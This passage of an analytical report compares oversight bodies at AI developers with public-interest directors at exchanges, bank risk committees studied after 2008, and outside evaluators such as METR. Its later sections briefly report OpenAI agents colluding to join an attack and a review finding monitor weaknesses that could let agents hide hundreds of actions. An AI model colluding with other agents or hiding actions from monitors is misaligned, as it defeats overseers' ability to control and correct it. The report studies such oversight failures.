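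The exchange then replaced the board with a much smaller one, independent of management and the brokers, and put regulation under a committee of those directors. New York's attorney general sued to recover some of the money under the state's nonprofit law. In 2008 an appeals court ended the case, in large part because the exchange had become part of a for-profit company. That outcome is a warning to anyone relying on an attorney general's power over a charity, and a good reason for officials to want OpenAI's promises in writing before it restructured.

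### Regulatory oversight committees at futures exchanges

American futures exchanges, where people trade contracts on things like oil, wheat and interest rates, must minimise conflicts of interest in their decisions. The statute calls this duty Core Principle 15 and leaves the details to a regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2006 the CFTC proposed that public directors make up at least half of each exchange's board. Exchanges objected, and the final version in 2007 asked for 35%.

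On a board of 20, that means seven public directors instead of ten. Ten could block a motion by voting together, while seven would need to persuade other directors to join them. The CFTC then suspended the standard while it worked out who counted as a public director. In 2009 it settled the definition, brought the standard into force and confirmed that the 35% requirement also applied to a board's executive committee. Otherwise, a board could move its important decisions to a small committee without public members.

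The percentage is a safe harbour. An exchange that follows all of the CFTC's practices can rely on having met the duty, though exchanges may try to meet it in other ways. This gives exchanges an incentive to comply without the CFTC having to prove that any particular board was biased.

The package also includes a regulatory oversight committee, on which only public directors may sit. The committee oversees how the exchange polices its own market, including the budget and staff for that work, and supervises the chief regulatory officer. Each year it writes an assessment for the board and the CFTC. The public directors are a minority on the board, but no one from the industry sits on the committee that handles the area where the conflict of interest is worst.

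OpenAI's Committee is the closest equivalent at an AI developer. Its veto gives it more formal power, but most of its members probably also sit on the company's board.

It is hard to say how well these committees work, because no published study appears to have compared an exchange's enforcement before and after it created one. The argument for them therefore rests mainly on their design. The CFTC, which regulates the exchanges, proposed further rules on their governance in 2010 and 2011, and again in 2024.

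### India's National Stock Exchange

India gave its regulator the most control over who represents the public. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) must approve each exchange's public-interest directors, and its rules require at least as many of them as shareholder directors. But SEBI's approval did not ensure vigilant directors at India's largest exchange.

Chitra Ramkrishna ran the National Stock Exchange from 2013 until late 2016. SEBI found that she had shared the exchange's financial projections, business plans and board agenda with a man she described as a yogi living in the Himalayas, and sought his advice on crucial decisions, according to Business Today's *Himalaya yogi ran NSE as puppet master, says SEBI* (2022). The case grew out of complaints about a senior appointment. SEBI's *Final Order against Ms. Chitra Ramkrishna and others* records that the exchange hired Anand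 Subramanian, then a vice president for leasing and repair services at another firm, as chief strategic adviser. He later became group operating officer.

The order's chronology reflects badly on the board. SEBI told the exchange to put the complaints before its directors and report back. SEBI sent reminders in October, November and December 2016 and again in May 2017, but the report of the board's nomination committee is dated 22 November 2017, thirteen months after the October reminder and nearly a year after Ramkrishna had left, citing personal reasons.

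An opinion article, BloombergQuint's *Chitra Ramkrishna SEBI Order*, accused the public-interest directors of concealing Ramkrishna's misconduct and of having "purposefully failed at the one responsibility they had". It criticized SEBI just as harshly for taking six years to prosecute. This is one commentator's view, and the directors might answer that they acted as soon as they understood the facts. But they could have contacted SEBI, and the record of reminders shows that SEBI was asking them for answers.

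In its February 2022 order, SEBI fined Ramkrishna 30 million rupees, about $400,000, and imposed smaller fines on the exchange, her predecessor Ravi Narain, Subramanian and the chief regulatory officer, according to The Tribune. The Tribune's list of those fined includes no public-interest director. Ramkrishna appealed, and her lawyer argued that SEBI had denied her a hearing and had no power to interfere in the exchange's internal management (Outlook Business, *SAT Admits Chitra Ramkrishna's Plea Against Sebi Order*). The exchange said that SEBI had since tightened its supervision (Business Standard, *Took measures to address concerns raised in Sebi's order*).

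If fines fall on executives and never on directors who stay silent, the directors have little personal reason to speak up. Requiring approval before they are appointed doesn't correct this. SEBI could have weighed the silent directors' conduct when it next considered them for a post, and said so publicly.

Scandals give a biased picture of public directors, because journalists rarely find out when one quietly talks colleagues out of a bad idea.

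### What AI developers lack, and what they have

The table compares these directors with the inside overseers at the two AI developers.

| Overseers | Who defines who qualifies | Who chooses them | Their share of power | Which public authority is behind them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-interest directors, Federal Home Loan Banks | Congress and FHFA | The board nominates, member institutions elect | At least two seats on boards of 14 to 22 | FHFA examines every bank each year |
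| Public directors, US futures exchanges | The CFTC | The exchange | 35% of the board, all of the regulatory oversight committee | The CFTC receives a yearly report |
| Public-interest directors, Indian exchanges | SEBI | The exchange, with SEBI's approval | At least as many seats as shareholders' directors | SEBI can investigate and fine |
| The Trust and its directors, Anthropic | The Trust agreement and the trustees | The trustees, with a committee's consent for one director | Four of seven seats when all are full | None with a specific role |
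| The Committee, OpenAI | The Foundation's board, within the limits it agreed with two states | The Foundation's board | Can halt a release | Two attorneys general hold written commitments |

The overseers at AI developers have much more formal power than public-interest directors required by law. Public-interest directors at a Federal Home Loan Bank cannot outvote the member directors, and Hutchins had no veto. If formal power mattered most, Anthropic's Trust would rank above every statutory scheme in the table.

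Another advantage of statutory directors is that the firm does not define who qualifies. FHFA's experience shows that the definition needs careful wording, because a phrase such as "representing" community interests lets a board pick someone it is comfortable with. A law for AI developers would have to be more specific. It might require one or two overseers who have tested advanced models themselves, and set a minimum time since they last worked for a developer. Anthropic's trustees could adopt such a rule without a law, but they could also drop it at any time.

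The developers could learn most from how these institutions report. Futures exchanges have yearly assessments, and each Federal Home Loan Bank has an advisory council that meets representatives of the board at least quarterly and sends FHFA its own annual analysis of the bank's work on low-income housing and community lending. The council can't overrule anyone, but it can criticize the bank to the regulator in a document that the bank's managers don't write. Neither the Trust nor the Committee is known to have a duty of this kind.

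A dissenting director can also take concerns to a supervisor. The SEC can remove an exchange director who fails, without good reason, to enforce the rules, and in 1938 it could question the exchange's governors about a vote it disliked. The attorneys general of California and Delaware do some of this for OpenAI, but they have no examiners who read the Committee's minutes every year. Supervisors have weaknesses too, as SEBI's six years and FHFA's withdrawn rule show. Still, a law that created public directors at AI developers without anyone to supervise them would probably produce boards much like the exchange's in 1938, but without a regulator like Douglas.

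A legislature would need years to set up such a supervisor. A much smaller law could give any trustee or Committee member the right to send a dissent, with the evidence behind it, to a named public official without breaching confidentiality. The law would have to bar the firm and its boards from removing anyone for using that right, since at both companies colleagues decide who keeps a seat.

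## What the 2008 financial crisis showed about independent directors and risk committees

Unlike the Federal Home Loan Banks, commercial banks differed widely in who sat on their boards when the financial crisis of 2007–2008 began. Some boards were almost entirely outsiders, while others included several executives. The same shock hit all of these banks within two years, so economists could check which kinds of board went with smaller losses.

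Most of these outside directors had no public mandate. Their job was to monitor managers for shareholders, and after the crisis many officials suspected they had done it badly.

### Independent boards and shareholders' losses

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 listed banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. Their shares lost an average of 29% from January 2007 to September 2008, and firms with more independent boards did worse. After allowing for country, industry, size, debt and the previous year's return, a firm whose board had ten percentage points more outside directors typically had a return about four points lower.

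Firms with more independent boards did not look riskier in 2006, either in their estimated chance of default or in how much their share prices moved, which is evidence against the idea that outside directors encouraged managers to gamble before the crisis. Firms with more institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, did look riskier. The better explanation for the worse returns of firms with more independent boards is that they raised more capital once the crisis had started. Of the 296 firms, 57 raised capital by selling new shares. Selling shares at a low price is expensive for existing shareholders, because much of the new money goes towards making the firm's debts safer. When firms announced these sales, their shares fell about 2.3% relative to the market over three days, while the cost of insuring their debts against default also fell. Among the 239 firms that had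 not raised capital, the link between independence and worse returns disappeared.

The well-known result that firms with independent boards did worse concerns shareholders' returns. Creditors and taxpayers would have wanted firms to raise capital, and those that did were somewhat less likely to drop off the stock exchange during the crisis, though the evidence for this is weak. Independent boards protected the public better than their firms' share prices suggest, but they raised capital after the losses had begun.

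The study defines independence loosely, counting any director who was not a full-time employee. A chief executive who had just retired from the same bank would qualify, though not under Nasdaq's rules. The database also covered the boards of fewer than half of the financial firms of that size.

An early version of *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009) used a broader measure to compare 98 large banks in 20 countries. A governance-rating firm had scored the banks on 25 features of their boards, such as independence, committees, size and transparency. Boards that served shareholders better got higher scores. Each extra point went with a return about five percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The quarter of banks with the worst returns scored about three points higher on average than the quarter with the best, which would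 account for roughly 15 percentage points of the 71-percentage-point gap in returns.

Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* reports that the published version covered 164 banks in 32 countries and reached the same conclusion. The banks that lost most in the crisis, 85% on average, had returned 39% in 2006, against 26% for the banks that later lost least. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) suggested that either the conventional view of good governance is wrong, or these banks took risks that investors liked until they led to losses. They favoured the second explanation because of the 2006 returns.

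Beltratti and Stulz therefore suspected that boards had encouraged risk before the crisis, while Erkens and colleagues found no sign that outside directors had. The studies measured different things, and a score built from 25 features gives little information about any one of them. In both studies, making a board more answerable to shareholders did not make a bank safer. Stulz (2012) went further in a set of conference slides, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis*, writing that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

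### Why outsiders did not restrain risk

Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, $5 from shareholders and $95 from depositors. A trader proposes a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15.

| Outcome | Bank as a whole | Shareholders | Depositors or their insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bet succeeds | +$10 | +$10 | $0 |
| The bet fails | −$15 | −$5 | −$10 |
| Average | −$2.50 | +$2.50 | −$5 |

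The bet loses money on average, but a director loyal to the shareholders should approve it, because shareholders can lose only the $5 they put in. Lenders would normally see the danger and demand higher interest, but depositors with government insurance have little reason to do so.

The example helps explain why diligent directors might not have restrained their banks, although real investments were more complicated and few bank directors in 2006 thought they were gambling with other people's deposits. Managers often want less risk than shareholders do, because they lose their jobs if the bank fails. An outsider who makes managers serve the shareholders may therefore push them towards more risk. *How does corporate governance affect bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in banks around the world from 2003 to 2011. Banks with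 governance that favoured shareholders held less capital, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer.

Another explanation is that directors did not understand what their banks owned. *The governance of risk management* cites a 2009 report for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that blamed boards' poor grasp of risk. Directors often did not know that their companies used complicated financial products made from bundles of loans. Many reformers concluded that boards needed more members with a background in finance.

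*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and had worse results during it. This complicates the case for appointing more experts. An earlier summary of the research, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2011), covers 2003 to 2008. It reports that banks with more experts entered the crisis with less capital, though not with more property loans, and that the result came mainly from the larger banks. Banks with larger and more independent boards tended to take less risk.

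Minton and colleagues suggested two reasons. Experts with a duty to shareholders may understand better than other directors that shareholders gain from risk, as in the table. Or they may be more comfortable with complicated products. The researchers found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

A smaller study supports the idea that experts may be too comfortable with risk. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 German cooperative banks. Those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better, and the researchers suspected overconfidence. Cooperative banks belong to their members, not to stock-market investors, so stock-market pressure can't explain the result, and loyalty to shareholders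 is probably only part of the explanation.

### Strong risk officers

It helps a bank to have somebody inside it whose whole job is to measure risk and who has enough standing to object, because directors who lack expertise miss risks and experts may welcome them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, whose study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, tested this on 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. From the companies' filings they built an index of how strong risk management was in each year, with six parts:

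1. whether the bank had a chief risk officer for the whole company
2. whether that person was an executive officer
3. whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
4. how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
6. whether that committee met more often than the average

They then compared the index with tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, a typical bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days. If a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, its shares fell 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the method. Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. These banks seemed at first to hold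 fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but that result faded once the researchers controlled more carefully for bank size.

Four of the six parts describe the risk officer, so the study is better evidence for a powerful officer than for a committee. Its figures on committees are discouraging. The committees met about five times a year on average, and in 69% of cases they had no independent director with any experience in finance.

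In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis, controlling for board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. A direct line to the board probably helps because a chief executive who wants a deal to go through can soften a warning before the directors hear it. But boards that already cared about risk may have been the ones that asked for the direct line.

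Outside banking, Christopher Ittner of the Wharton School and a co-author surveyed 297 listed companies in 28 countries. According to the co-author's 2017 article in Board Agenda, companies whose boards were more involved in overseeing risk had better-developed risk management and, later, less volatile share prices, and performed no worse. The survey paper, *The Influence of Board of Directors’ Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity*, found no evidence that having a dedicated risk committee affected how involved the board was. Boards that handed all the work to committees were less involved than boards that kept it for themselves, and involvement was highest when both the full board and a committee had defined duties.

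### Boards are not assigned at random

Banks chose whether to have outsiders on the board or a well-paid risk officer, and the reasons for those choices may also have affected their losses. Comparing banks' losses is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial would be.

Banks with large trading businesses may recruit financial experts because they need them. Riskier banks would then have more experts on their boards even if the experts had not made them riskier. Minton and colleagues tested whether dominant chief executives explained the pattern, but that test does not rule out this explanation, because a bank can need experts without having a dominant chief executive.

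A cautious culture may lead a bank both to promote its risk officer and to avoid dangerous investments, and the officer may then get credit for the culture's effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that culture matters and changes slowly. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 financial crisis, when Russia defaulted, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not improve it faster than other banks. According to Stulz's slides, for large banks, each percentage point of lower return in 1998 predicted a return one point lower in the 2008 crisis.

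Because banks choose whether to hire a strong risk officer, comparing banks can also hide the benefit of having one. A bank that plans to take big risks may hire a strong risk officer because of them. If it then does about as badly as a cautious bank without one, the officer will look useless in a simple comparison, even if the bank would have done worse otherwise.

Studies of bank governance can only partly rule out other explanations for their results. Beltratti and Stulz measured boards in 2006 and pointed out that banks could hardly have chosen their directors in expectation of a crisis that nobody foresaw. That is right, but a common cause, such as a bank's culture, could still have shaped both its board and its performance. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the bank that stays constant. But a bank that has had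 a bad year may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. After further tests, they concluded that such changes in attitude to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but admitted that it was very difficult to separate their effect from that of the risk officer's promotion.

All these bank studies also cover much the same event, and several include many of the same large American banks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate crises would be.

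### Lehman Brothers and the Walker Review

Case histories can't settle cause and effect either, but they show details about committees that a yes-or-no variable misses. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off a panic, had only one manager on its board, the chief executive Richard Fuld. Henry Kaufman, an economist famous on Wall Street for his gloomy forecasts, chaired the board's finance and risk committee, which met twice in 2006 and twice in 2007.

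Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman's managers exceeded the firm's own risk limits and left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests. The firm also replaced its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007, after she argued against some of its growing exposures. Because the risk committee met only twice a year, even a pessimist with Kaufman's experience had little chance of noticing which investments the tests omitted. Valukas found no strong ground for suing the outside directors over any of this, so a board can fail at overseeing risk without breaking the law.

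The British government asked David Walker, a veteran banker and regulator, to review how banks governed themselves. His final report, in November 2009, recommended that large banks and life insurers have a board risk committee separate from the audit committee. Walker also recommended that the chief risk officer report to that committee as well as to the chief executive or finance director, and that management be unable to dismiss the officer without the board's agreement. He wanted outside directors of a major bank to spend at least 30 to 36 days a year on the role, and the risk committee to publish how often it met and whether it had taken outside advice.

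He thought, however, that boards had failed more because directors did not challenge executives than because of how the boards were organised. Regulators can require a committee and count its meetings, but it is much harder for them to make directors challenge executives.

### The rules since 2010, and Silicon Valley Bank

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make large listed bank holding companies set up risk committees. Each committee had to include independent directors and at least one expert who had managed risk at a large, complex firm. Congress raised the asset threshold from $10 billion to $50 billion in 2018. Under the Federal Reserve's 2014 rules, an independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. The largest banks must also have a chief risk officer who reports to the committee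 and the chief executive.

Much of this matches what the studies found, though the evidence for requiring a committee is weaker than the evidence for requiring a risk officer. There is little research on what the rules achieved. Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* (2018) examined US banks that had adopted stricter practices after regulators stepped in. Banks whose boards set out how much risk the bank was willing to take performed significantly better, and the practice was also strongly linked with tail risk. Again, the banks were not a random group. *Will financial reforms really help prevent another financial crisis* (2018), an article from the business school IESE about a review by two of its professors, describes the effectiveness of the reforms as "still under debate".

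Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, nine times as many meetings as Lehman's held in a year. But the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, so for much of that time the committee met without the person responsible for telling it about problems.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held managers accountable for them. The bank had put depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. When its own model showed that it was breaching its limits on this risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. This removed the breach from the reports without reducing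 the risk. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors for being slow to act on problems they had already identified.

The committee's 18 meetings suggest that directors knew something was wrong. But meeting often may help a committee only slightly if managers can redefine the figures it depends on.

### What carries over to an AI safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has powers that no bank risk committee had, including the power to halt a release. The table compares the committee with the American rules for the largest banks.

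| Rule for the largest US banks | What the public knows about OpenAI's Committee |
| --- | --- |
| An independent director chairs it | Zico Kolter, who has no seat on the company's board, is the chair |
| At least one member has managed risk at a large, complex firm | Kolter and Paul Christiano bring technical knowledge of AI, and Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency |
| It meets at least quarterly and keeps records | OpenAI is not known to have published the number of meetings or any minutes |
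| The risk officer reports to it and to the chief executive | The head of safety is not known to report to the Committee |

The last row matters most, because the evidence from banks is better for a strong risk officer with a direct line to the board than for any feature of a committee. That evidence strengthens the case for having OpenAI's head of safety also report to the Committee, and for letting the Committee block that person's removal. The Committee should worry more about a long vacancy in that post than about a missed meeting.

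Ittner's survey suggests that directors outside the risk committee should keep duties of their own. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had only two members at the time of the company's filing, so the rest of the board could easily come to think of safety as those two people's job.

The finding about experts applies less well to AI developers. The bank directors in Minton and colleagues' study owed their duty to shareholders, whereas an alignment researcher on OpenAI's Committee must put the mission first. The bank data include almost nobody with both expert knowledge and a duty to the public. The result is therefore not a good reason to keep specialists off such a committee, although the German study is a reminder that people who know a technology well can be too relaxed about it.

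Share prices can also be a misleading way to judge an AI safety committee. The independent boards that made their firms raise capital looked bad by that measure, and a committee that delayed a valuable model probably would too.

The largest difference between banks and AI developers is who would bear the loss. Shareholders of Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank lost nearly everything, so directors loyal to them had a strong reason to avoid outright failure, but the banks failed anyway. Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Courts could make a developer pay them damages, but only up to what the company is worth, and the victims would first have to prove that the model caused the harm. In the table of the bank's bet, the last column would grow while the shareholders' column stayed much the same. Loyalty to shareholders may still help prevent small, embarrassing failures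 at a developer, but it is least effective at preventing the most harmful ones.

Banks also have an agreed measure of safety. Regulators can tell a bank that its capital is too low and by how much, and the bank can sell shares to make up the difference. Safety committees have no comparable figure for how much protection a model needs, so managers at AI developers have even more room to change the assumptions than Silicon Valley Bank's managers did.

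Having such a figure also let independent bank directors act usefully after the losses had started. An AI developer can withdraw a model from sale, but it can't take back a stolen copy or instructions that a user has already received. Its overseers would therefore have much less left to protect if they waited until the damage was visible, as the bank boards mostly did.

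## How inside overseers compare with outside evaluators and auditors

Large banks have risk committees, but regulators also keep examiners in the banks' offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic used this comparison in October 2026 to explain why it was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, an evaluator comes at the developer's invitation and can do little except report.

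### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tested models for the main developers for years. The work was informal at first, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that it had tried out some testing procedures with Anthropic and OpenAI without a formal arrangement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

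Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, though Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR's other staff can't see the team's work.

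Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR's terms look like the result of hard bargaining.

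In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

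Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold details, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

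METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

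METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's trustees or directors could have made the same comparison before publication.

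### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises the terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
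| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by reward | A broader second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, so that researchers can monitor and correct training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

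OpenAI's outside assessors are credible organisations with useful projects, but they have far less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to examine internal incidents.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report. But if an engineer said that a team had skipped a test and left no record, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it, and Apollo could report only the refusal.

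In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissals as an excuse to limit auditors' access. The Committee does not appear to have said whether it considers the November agreements sufficient.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR published its investigation on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. METR's *Featured Research* says it takes no compensation for such work, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

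OpenAI had no settled rules for such an investigation. According to Korbak and colleagues, it was writing its internal policies as events unfolded, and METR's work depended on close contact with Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. The investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration rather than on whether managers or the Committee had supervised the test properly.

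During the same weeks, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

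### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments but cannot block a launch. Developers give them access by agreement. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release.

Their findings can still change a product quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

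Government evaluators can compare a model's answers with classified information, which makes them the best judges of some nuclear and military risks. They answer to elected politicians, so their priorities can change when the government does. The UK and US AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Government evaluators can pass a warning to security agencies without publishing it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they find.

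### Paid auditors

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, less than 0.5% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, so it hardly depends on the fee. But the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Several evaluators have argued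 in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and made the board's audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

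Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke, but in both cases auditors are tempted to give a false pass if the client chooses them.

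METR relies on donors instead of fees, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Few evaluators could raise that much, which is why Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

### Meta's Oversight Board

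Meta's Oversight Board is outside the company, but Meta set it up and funds it through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose other members. The board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, and Meta must comply unless that would break the law. Meta must answer the board's recommendations on wider policy, but may reject them.

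The board has used both its power and its freedom to criticise. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite ban with a defined penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. That year the board also said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, its Oversight Board could only criticise the changes and rule on individual posts. Restoring a post has almost no effect on Meta's business, and companies give up control over such decisions far more readily than control over strategy.

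### The same tests for both

The table applies the same tests to inside overseers and to each kind of outside body.

| Body | Who chooses it | Strongest power | What it sees | Ties to the developer | Who can correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust, Anthropic | Trustees elect successors | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Material it requests, with exceptions | Cash fees; no shares | The company and large stockholders; founders and staff may be able to overrule it |
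| The Committee, OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Halts a release | Mostly managers' briefings | Most members probably also direct the company | The Foundation's board; two attorneys general |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic invites it | Publishes findings | Nearly what risk staff see | No fee; needs access | Its donors; Anthropic, if it ends the access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Publish within limits | Whatever their scope covers | Differ; Goodfire is closest to a contractor | OpenAI, if it doesn't renew |
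| Government institutes | Governments | Warn the developer and officials | Models, by agreement | Need the developer's cooperation | Ministers and legislators |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Reports to Anthropic | More limited access than METR for now | Joint business and direct funding | Anthropic, as client |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs | Overrules Meta on single posts | What Meta supplies for each case | Funding through a trust | Its trustees |

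METR's team probably sees more raw evidence than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Committee, because it works with the systems every day. It can also examine models that the developer never releases, which a veto over releases doesn't cover. In its assessments of several companies, such as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR periodically reviews a whole company instead of one model at its launch.

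The inside overseers have more power, since the Committee can stop a model launch and none of the outsiders in the table can. Inside overseers are also harder to remove. Anthropic might end METR's access by declining to renew an agreement, while removing the Trust takes a vote under the company's constitution.

Outsiders have no clear advantage in how they are appointed, because developers choose them, much as Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. A developer that disliked one evaluator's findings could invite a gentler one next time. Outsiders also face little accountability. The United States has a public regulator for the auditors of listed companies, but evaluators of AI models have no equivalent. METR has adopted some good habits voluntarily. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and it disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which it believes nobody accessed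 sensitive information.

### Power without candour, candour without power

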